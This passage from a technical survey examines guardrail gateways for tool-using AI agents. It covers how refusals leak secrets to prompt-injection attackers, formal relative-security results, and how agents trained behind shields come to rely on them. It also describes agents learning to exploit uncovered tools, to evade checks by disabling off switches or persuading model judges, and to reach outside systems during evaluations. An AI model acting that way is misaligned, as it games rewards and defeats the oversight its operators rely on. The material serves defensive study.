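Searching for the refund limit with real refunds would be conspicuous because every approval pays out money. A preview function would allow the same search without any payouts. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a gateway whose tools can show what a call would do without doing it, so a reviewer can examine the result first. A gateway should restrict previews as carefully as real calls, since both reveal where the limit is.

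#### Causality laundering

Replies to tool calls go to the agent, while an outside attacker usually sees only what the agent sends. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) explains how information from those replies can reach the attacker. A hijacked agent requests something protected, and the gateway refuses. If a missing item would have produced a different error, the refusal shows that the item exists. The agent can then tell the attacker in a message that the rules allow.

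The refusal gave the model information and affected what it wrote next. Ordinary provenance records don't capture this connection because the refused call returned no data to trace.

Chinaei's defense, ARM, records each refusal as an event and links it to the agent's next tool call. ARM blocks any call that traces back to a refusal through such a link. It also tracks data through several steps and can assign different trust levels to fields of the same record.

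In the tests, ARM blocked all three attack scenarios, and a simpler provenance check missed all three. Each check took less than a millisecond. But Chinaei built the scenarios by hand to require the features ARM adds, and used no live model. The tests confirm the mechanism works as designed but do not measure how many real leaks it would catch or how much ordinary work it would block.

### What it costs to hide refusals

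The gateway could give the same reply whenever it refuses a request. If the shop's agent asks for another customer's order, the gateway can reply as if the order does not exist. This hides the reason for the refusal, but the agent can still tell a refused refund from an approved one, so the ten-step search still works.

Uniform replies also remove the explanations that help agents recover. A reasonable compromise is to explain public rules, such as the need for a customer's confirmation, and give a uniform reply when the reason depends on private data. The shop could also publish its refund limit, so that searching for it reveals nothing new.

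Limiting attempts reduces what an attacker can learn. Three yes-or-no answers narrow 1,024 possibilities only to 128. ARM allows 100 calls to each tool per session, which may stop a runaway agent but is enough for ten complete ten-call searches. The limit must also count approved requests, because otherwise an attacker could raise the amount one dollar at a time and learn the maximum allowed amount from a single refusal.

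It is hard to decide whose attempts to count. If the shop counts them separately for each case, an attacker can open new cases by sending more emails. If all cases share one allowance, an attacker can use it up and leave genuine customers waiting. An honest agent that needs several tries to format a call correctly will also run out sooner.

Tracking the influence of refusals, as ARM does, has the greatest drawbacks. Nobody can see whether a refusal influenced the model's next step, so ARM treats the next call as influenced. Chinaei acknowledges that this will block some harmless calls and miss leaks that occur several steps later. Taken literally, the published procedure goes further and blocks every call that directly follows a refusal. Since that block is itself a refusal, it would block the following call too, and one mistake could stop the agent for the rest of the session. For example,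 after a refused $450 refund, the shop's agent couldn't ask a manager for approval. A less strict version might apply the rule only to messages that leave the company.

### Comparing the agent with one that ignores injections

Noninterference, which requires that changing a secret never changes what an attacker sees, would rule out all these leaks. It would also block much of an agent's work, since telling customers about their orders means sending out private data. Dongol proposes a weaker requirement, relative security, under which prompt injection must not let an attacker learn anything that the task itself would never reveal.

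The comparison is between an agent whose model may obey instructions in untrusted text and a reference program that carries out the same plan but never obeys such instructions. Both run behind the same gateway, which Dongol calls a monitor.

Say that an attacker can separate two secrets, s₁ and s₂, if some message from the attacker leads to different visible results depending on which secret the system holds. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets,

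the attacker can separate s₁ and s₂ using the agent ⇒ the attacker can separate s₁ and s₂ using the reference program.

The attacker may send a different message to the reference program, but both systems must start with the same stored data.

In Dongol's example, Alice authorizes her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the agent an instruction to send the calendar, without requesting a meeting, and the agent obeys. This breaks noninterference and exceeds what Alice authorized, but relative security accepts it because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar by requesting a meeting. If the agent also holds a password reset code, and an injected instruction makes it include the code in its reply, then the agent is not relatively secure, because no message would make the reference program reveal the code.

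#### Which gateway rules pass

Dongol applied the definition to 25 small example agents and checked the proofs with the Isabelle proof assistant. The table shows some of the main results. Each "secure" verdict covers a whole class of injected calls, under the assumptions of its proof.

| Gateway rule | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw every tool that an injection could use as soon as the agent reads untrusted text | Secure | The gateway refuses the injected call, and the attacker does not see the refusal |
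| Withdraw the sending tool only after the agent has also read a secret | Leaks | An injected call can send the secret first |
| Return the tools for the next task while the old text is still in the context | Leaks | The model can still obey the old text |
| Return the tools only when the model starts with an empty context | Secure | The old instructions are gone |
| Allow one message, which the agent sends before reading untrusted text | Secure | No message is left for an injection to use |
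| Allow one message, which the agent has not yet sent when it reads untrusted text | Leaks | An injected message can go first |
| Have the user approve the next use of a tool | Leaks | An injected call can use the approval |
| Have the user approve one exact call | Secure, unless the attacker can see timing | Only the approved message goes out, but an injection can change when |
| Allow an internal tool only for users with a certain private setting | Secure, unless the attacker can see refusals | A visible refusal reveals the setting |

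The shop's manager should therefore approve a specific refund on a specific order instead of allowing the agent to make "one refund". The verdicts are also another reason to start each case with an empty context, provided that no memory carries over text from earlier cases.

The first rule in the table gives the broadest guarantee but prevents the most work. Like the FIDES policy, it would stop the shop's agent from paying any refund once the agent had read the customer's email. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference program loses the tool too. As Dongol points out, a gateway that refuses every call satisfies relative security.

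Permitted calls can also leak information. Suppose the gateway lets an agent fetch only one public web page. The address contains no secret, but an injected instruction could make the agent fetch the page only if a secret has a certain value. An attacker who sees whether the fetch happens learns one bit about the secret.

#### What the definition leaves out

Relative security checks which secrets an attacker could tell apart with some message, but not how much one message reveals. Suppose the reference program reveals only whether a refund request is within the secret limit, while a hijacked agent sends the limit itself. For any two limits, some refund request would tell them apart, so relative security accepts the agent, even though its attacker needs one message instead of ten to learn the limit. Dongol also defines a stricter version, in which the attacker's messages to the reference program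 can't depend on the secret, and this version rejects such cases.

The theory covers only leaks, so it doesn't address an injection that reveals nothing but makes the agent pay a refund nobody is owed. It also assumes that the agent fixes its plan before reading untrusted text. The shop's agent chooses each call as it goes, so a reference program would have no plan to follow. The shop could use the theory for routine refunds if ordinary code carried out the steps in a fixed order.

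The proofs also do not cover a model that changes its behavior after a refusal, such as a hijacked agent that tries a different call when the first one fails. Dongol assumes that the gateway's answers do not affect when the model obeys injected text.

### Does the guarantee hold for every model?

Pan and Hou call the guarantees of their gateway, LEANGUARD, "model-agnostic", meaning that a company can replace the model and keep the same protection. This holds for fixed rules because LEANGUARD's verdict depends on the proposed call, the facts in the company's systems and the record of earlier events, not on which model proposed the call. If every relevant call passes through the gateway and the facts are correct, no model can get a forbidden call through.

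The tests support this. On τ²-bench, LEANGUARD let through no forbidden calls from any of the five Qwen models, and NOMOS's rules sharply reduced violations with two different models. But results that depend on more than the rules varied with the model, as the DTap test of the strict policy shows. Each pair of figures gives the result without the gateway, then with it.

| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
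|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.7% → 3.3% | 20.2% → 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 53.1% → 3.4% | 31.9% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6% → 7.5% | 59.8% → 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.4% → 11.0% | 67.4% → 12.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.3% → 3.7% | 74.9% → 18.1% |

Behind the same gateway, attacks on the 9B model succeeded more than three times as often as attacks on the smallest model. If the gateway worked as proved, the successful attacks used permitted calls or the agents' written output. The largest model was less vulnerable than the 9B model, so size alone does not explain the differences.

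Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover harm that the access policy permits. The shop's $500 daily limit allows up to $15,000 in wrongful refunds over 30 days. A model that accepts every false claim could reach that total without exceeding the limit, while one that checks claims more carefully might lose very little.

The claim also becomes weaker when a model helps make the decisions. In Pan and Hou's system, a second model reviews risky actions before the gateway runs them. Removing this reviewer raised the rate of unreviewed risky operations from 0.5% to 6.3%. Some of that increase follows from how the rate is defined, but the low rate still depended on a model as well as on fixed checks. A model also decides how much scrutiny each task needs, and it initially chose the wrong level for about 3.4% of tasks. A different model might do better or worse at either job,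 and the published tests do not compare models in these roles.

Pan and Hou found that agents completed fewer tasks when every task went through the full set of reviews (85.2%) than when the amount of review depended on the risk (88.9%). They attribute the difference to timeouts and unnecessary interruptions on simple tasks.

Complete mediation is harder to maintain with some models than with others. A weak model may never notice an open network route or a password in a file, while a stronger one may find and use it. In both cases the guarantee wrongly assumes that no call can bypass the gateway, but the error shows only when the stronger model makes such a call. If the shop changes models, it can keep its refund rule and any proof about the code that enforces it. It must retest how often the new model pays wrongful refunds within the limit, how much work it completes, and whether it can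 reach the payment service without going through the gateway.

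## What does a model learn when it is trained behind a gateway?

The shop could improve its agent through reinforcement learning, having it practice on thousands of simulated cases and rewarding the runs that go well. This changes the model itself. A refusal can also change what an agent does, but only within that session. For example, explanations led Sankar and colleagues' agents to repeat fewer blocked calls. Habits learned in training carry over to new sessions, so a model trained behind a gateway still has them when the gateway fails.

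### Shields

A system that learns by trial and error will try some dangerous actions. To prevent this, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a checker called a shield between the learner and its environment. A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions from the learner's options before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the action the learner has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

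A program computes the shield from a set of safety rules and a simplified model of the environment that includes every possible outcome of each action. The shield permits only actions after which the learner can still keep the rules, even if the environment always responds in the worst way the model allows.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 liters and must not overflow. An open valve lets in up to 2 liters a second, and once open, it must stay open for three seconds. That can add 6 liters, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. A checker that looked only at the current level would allow opening it at 98, and the tank could overflow before the valve could be closed.

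Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties:

- **Correctness.** The learner never breaks the rules, during training or afterwards, as long as the shield stays on and the environment does only what the simplified model allows.
- **Minimum interference.** The shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation.

Neither property covers what the learner would do without the shield. In tests with grid worlds, a simulated car, a video game and the tank, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training.

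### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts 47 published works by how their methods change the learner's actions. Suppose the shop has paid $300 in refunds today and the model tries to pay another $450, which would break the $500 limit.

- **Masking** removes the option in advance. The gateway could hide the refund tool, so the model has to choose something else.
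- **Replacement** swaps the refund for another safe action. This could be a random one or a fixed fallback, such as passing the case to a manager.
- **Projection** swaps it for the nearest safe action, here a refund of $200. This needs a measure of distance, which is easy to define between two amounts but not between a refund and an email.

Masking leaves the model's preference for the forbidden action in place. Suppose a model would request a forbidden refund with probability 0.6, pass the case to a manager with probability 0.3 and ask the customer a question with probability 0.1. Masking the refund divides the other two probabilities by 0.4, raising them to 0.75 and 0.25. Training on those two choices gives no direct signal against the refund, so the model may well request it once the mask is removed.

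### Who gets the credit

A post-posed shield replaces the learner's unsafe actions with safe ones before they reach the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues say the trainer can either punish an unsafe proposal or give it the reward that the safe replacement earned. They point out that giving it the replacement's reward can make unsafe proposals part of the best strategy. They also say the shield has to stay on after training in both cases, because even punishment doesn't guarantee that the learner will stop proposing unsafe actions.

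Suppose that in the shop's practice cases, the right response to the $450 request is to pass it to a manager, which earns a reward of 1. If the model requests the refund, the gateway passes the case to a manager instead. The shop also has a gift-voucher tool that it forgot to include in its rules, and simulated customers prefer vouchers to waiting.

| The model proposes | What happens | Reward | Reward with a penalty of 0.2 for unsafe proposals | If the gateway fails open |
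|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the case to a manager | The manager gets the case | 1 | 1 | The manager gets the case |
| A $450 refund | The manager gets the case | 1 | 0.8 | The shop exceeds its limit |
| A $450 voucher | The customer gets the voucher | 1.5 | 1.5 | The customer gets the voucher |

Leave the voucher aside at first. If the model requests the refund in a share p of these cases, its average reward without a penalty is

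(1 − p) × 1 + p × 1 = 1

whatever p is, so training gives the model no reason to stop. With the penalty, the average is 1 − 0.2p, which is highest when the model never requests the refund.

The difference matters when the gateway fails. If it fails open on a day with 100 such cases, a model that still requests the refund in 30% of them pays out $13,500, while one that does so in 1% pays out $450. A voting gateway fails closed, but these requests could still get through if an attacker controlled f+1 replicas or if a route around the gateway were open.

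Training can even strengthen the habit. If the model sometimes makes mistakes when it picks a safe action itself, those choices might get an average reward of only 0.9. An unsafe proposal that the gateway always replaces with the right action gets a reward of 1, so the model gets more reward by leaving the decision to the gateway.

Now let the model send vouchers in a share q of the cases. Its average reward becomes

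1 − 0.2p + 0.5q

and training pushes q up. A larger penalty for refused refunds doesn't change this, because the gateway never refuses a voucher. A missing rule is already a flaw that every replica shares. Without training, the model might exploit it only now and then, but training on this reward would make it routine.

### How much learners come to rely on the check

Krasowski and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor drone, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. They tested three kinds of safety check, and all three kept both systems safe. Replacing unsafe actions gave the highest reward on average, and adding a penalty for proposing them increased it further.

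The table shows how often the check still had to change the drone's action after training, first without a penalty and then with one. It covers four of the algorithms: SAC, TD3 and two versions of PPO.

| Learning algorithm | Replacement by a backup controller | Replacement by a random safe action | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, fixed list of actions | 41% → 1% | 2% → 0% | 46% → 2% |
| PPO, continuous actions | 27% → 8% | 23% → 10% | 47% → 44% |
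| SAC | 17% → 4% | 5% → 5% | 52% → 49% |
| TD3 | 5% → 5% | 12% → 13% | 26% → 26% |

The first row fits the shop example well. With a competent backup controller, unsafe proposals had little downside, and the learner kept making them until they were penalized. Random replacement led to much less reliance there, probably because a random safe action is usually worse than a well-chosen one and so acts as a penalty. But the penalty hardly affected TD3, so it does not work reliably.

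PPO with a fixed list of actions also learned to fly without violations when it trained with no check. Unlike the protected learners, it had experienced the consequences of its unsafe actions. Training without a check isn't dependable either, since the other three algorithms in the table had violation rates of 94% to 96% after training that way.

More recent work on shields treats the missing experience as an advantage. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in small grid worlds, one of which contains a pursuer. The paper counts it as a benefit that a shielded agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error to avoid the pursuer. That makes sense if the shield never fails, but an agent whose shield fails may face the pursuer without having learned to avoid it.

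### Training language-model agents on the rules

Most of this evidence comes from robots and games. Experiments that train language-model agents with blocked or penalized tool calls are harder to find. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) comes close with a rule language that can block a call before it runs or score a finished run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied.

Elkoussy and Perez used the score to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 practice tasks. Half of the reward came from the score, a quarter from the final answer, and a quarter from how closely the run matched a reference solution.

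| Measure on 360 test tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average rule score (maximum 1) | 0.562 | 0.775 |
| Correct answers | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Average number of tool calls | 50.5 | 9.1 |

The model's share of correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% on 39 further tasks whose patterns had not appeared in training. The model had evidently learned more than a few fixed sequences of calls, and following the rules did not make it less useful.

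These rules gave the model much more information than a gateway's rules would. Elkoussy and Perez derived them from a correct run of each task, so they specified which tools to call, in what order and with which values. A rule that only forbids refunds above a limit gives far less help with the rest of the job. The experiment used one small model and artificial arithmetic tools. The rules scored the training runs rather than blocking calls, so the results can't show whether a model comes to rely on a gateway.

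Rewards based only on the result seem more likely to produce that reliance. *SENTINEL* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a reward based on whether the final interaction satisfies the user's request and the environment's constraints. Suppose the shop used a reward like this behind its gateway. An agent that requested a forbidden refund, was refused and then passed the case to a manager would get the same reward as one that went to the manager at once. The problem is the same as in the shop example, even though the gateway here only refuses calls and never replaces them.

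### Learning to get past the check

A learner may also discover that it can avoid the check. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this depends on what the training algorithm optimizes. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action that the environment actually receives, ends up with the behavior that would be best if nobody changed its actions. An algorithm that simply looks for the behavior with the highest total reward treats the check as one more part of the environment, and it has two ways to gain from avoiding it:

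- It can steer toward situations where the check restricts it less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch.
- It can shape its proposals so that the check does not react to them. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which a learner found inputs that fooled a trained filter.

An algorithm that ignores the check is not necessarily safe. A Q-learner has no incentive to get around the shop's gateway, but it still gives the highest value to whatever would earn the most reward without one. Language model training often scores whole runs, as Elkoussy and Perez did, so it is probably closer to the second kind of algorithm.

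This makes training against a model judge risky. An agent can get past a fixed limit only by complying or by finding something the rules don't cover, but it can also persuade a judge that reads its explanations. Rewarding the agent for passing the judge gives it thousands of chances to learn how. The shop would do better to penalize violations of fixed rules and keep the judge's verdicts out of the reward.

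### What the shop can do about it

#### Penalize refused calls

The simplest remedy is a small penalty for each refused call, and the drone results support it for some algorithms. But penalties can also hurt learning. In the larger of two grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, the only learner that found the best route had a shield without penalties and could offer three ranked actions at each step. The learners with penalties ended up with worse routes.

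A model trained with penalties also learns any mistakes in the rules. AWS's sample rule, for example, wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500. Someone can correct the rule in a minute, but a model that has learned to avoid such refunds may keep avoiding them until it is trained further. Elkoussy and Perez did not study how errors in their rules affect what a model learns.

#### Test the model without the gateway

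The shop can occasionally run the trained model in a sandbox with simulated payments, where the gateway records its verdict on each call but blocks nothing. In the example, this would show whether the model requests the forbidden refund in 30% of cases or 1%. The sandbox must have no connection to the real payment service, because some agents have reached outside systems during evaluations.

The drone figures are only indirect evidence of what such a test would find, because the check was still on. Each correction kept the drone in a safe state, where the controller had plenty of practice. Without the check, one bad action could lead to a state the controller had never seen, and its next action might be worse. The intervention rates may therefore understate the danger, which is a good reason to run the test with the gateway's blocking switched off.

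#### Keep some rules out of training

If the reward covers every rule, a low violation rate after training could mean either that the model has learned not to make wrongful payments or that it has learned exactly what the rules catch. To find out which, the shop can leave a few rules out of the reward and use them only for testing. For example, it might train on the refund limit and then count how often the model sends vouchers to customers who are owed nothing.

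A model still learns about a rule left out of the reward formula if the gateway enforces that rule during training. A blocked voucher leaves the customer unsatisfied, which lowers the reward. The gateway in the simulated shop should therefore record violations of these test rules without blocking them. Once the model has been trained to stop a violation that a test rule revealed, the shop needs a new rule for the next test.

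The evidence for this remedy is thin. Elkoussy and Perez held back task patterns and tool names, and the model did better on both, which suggests that good habits can carry over to new situations. But they did not hold back any rules. A test rule also detects only harm that somebody thought to write down. To find other harm, people at the shop would have to read the runs with the highest rewards and ask why they scored so well. If they find that sending a voucher gets a reward of 1.5 when the right action gets 1, they should correct the reward as well as the rules.
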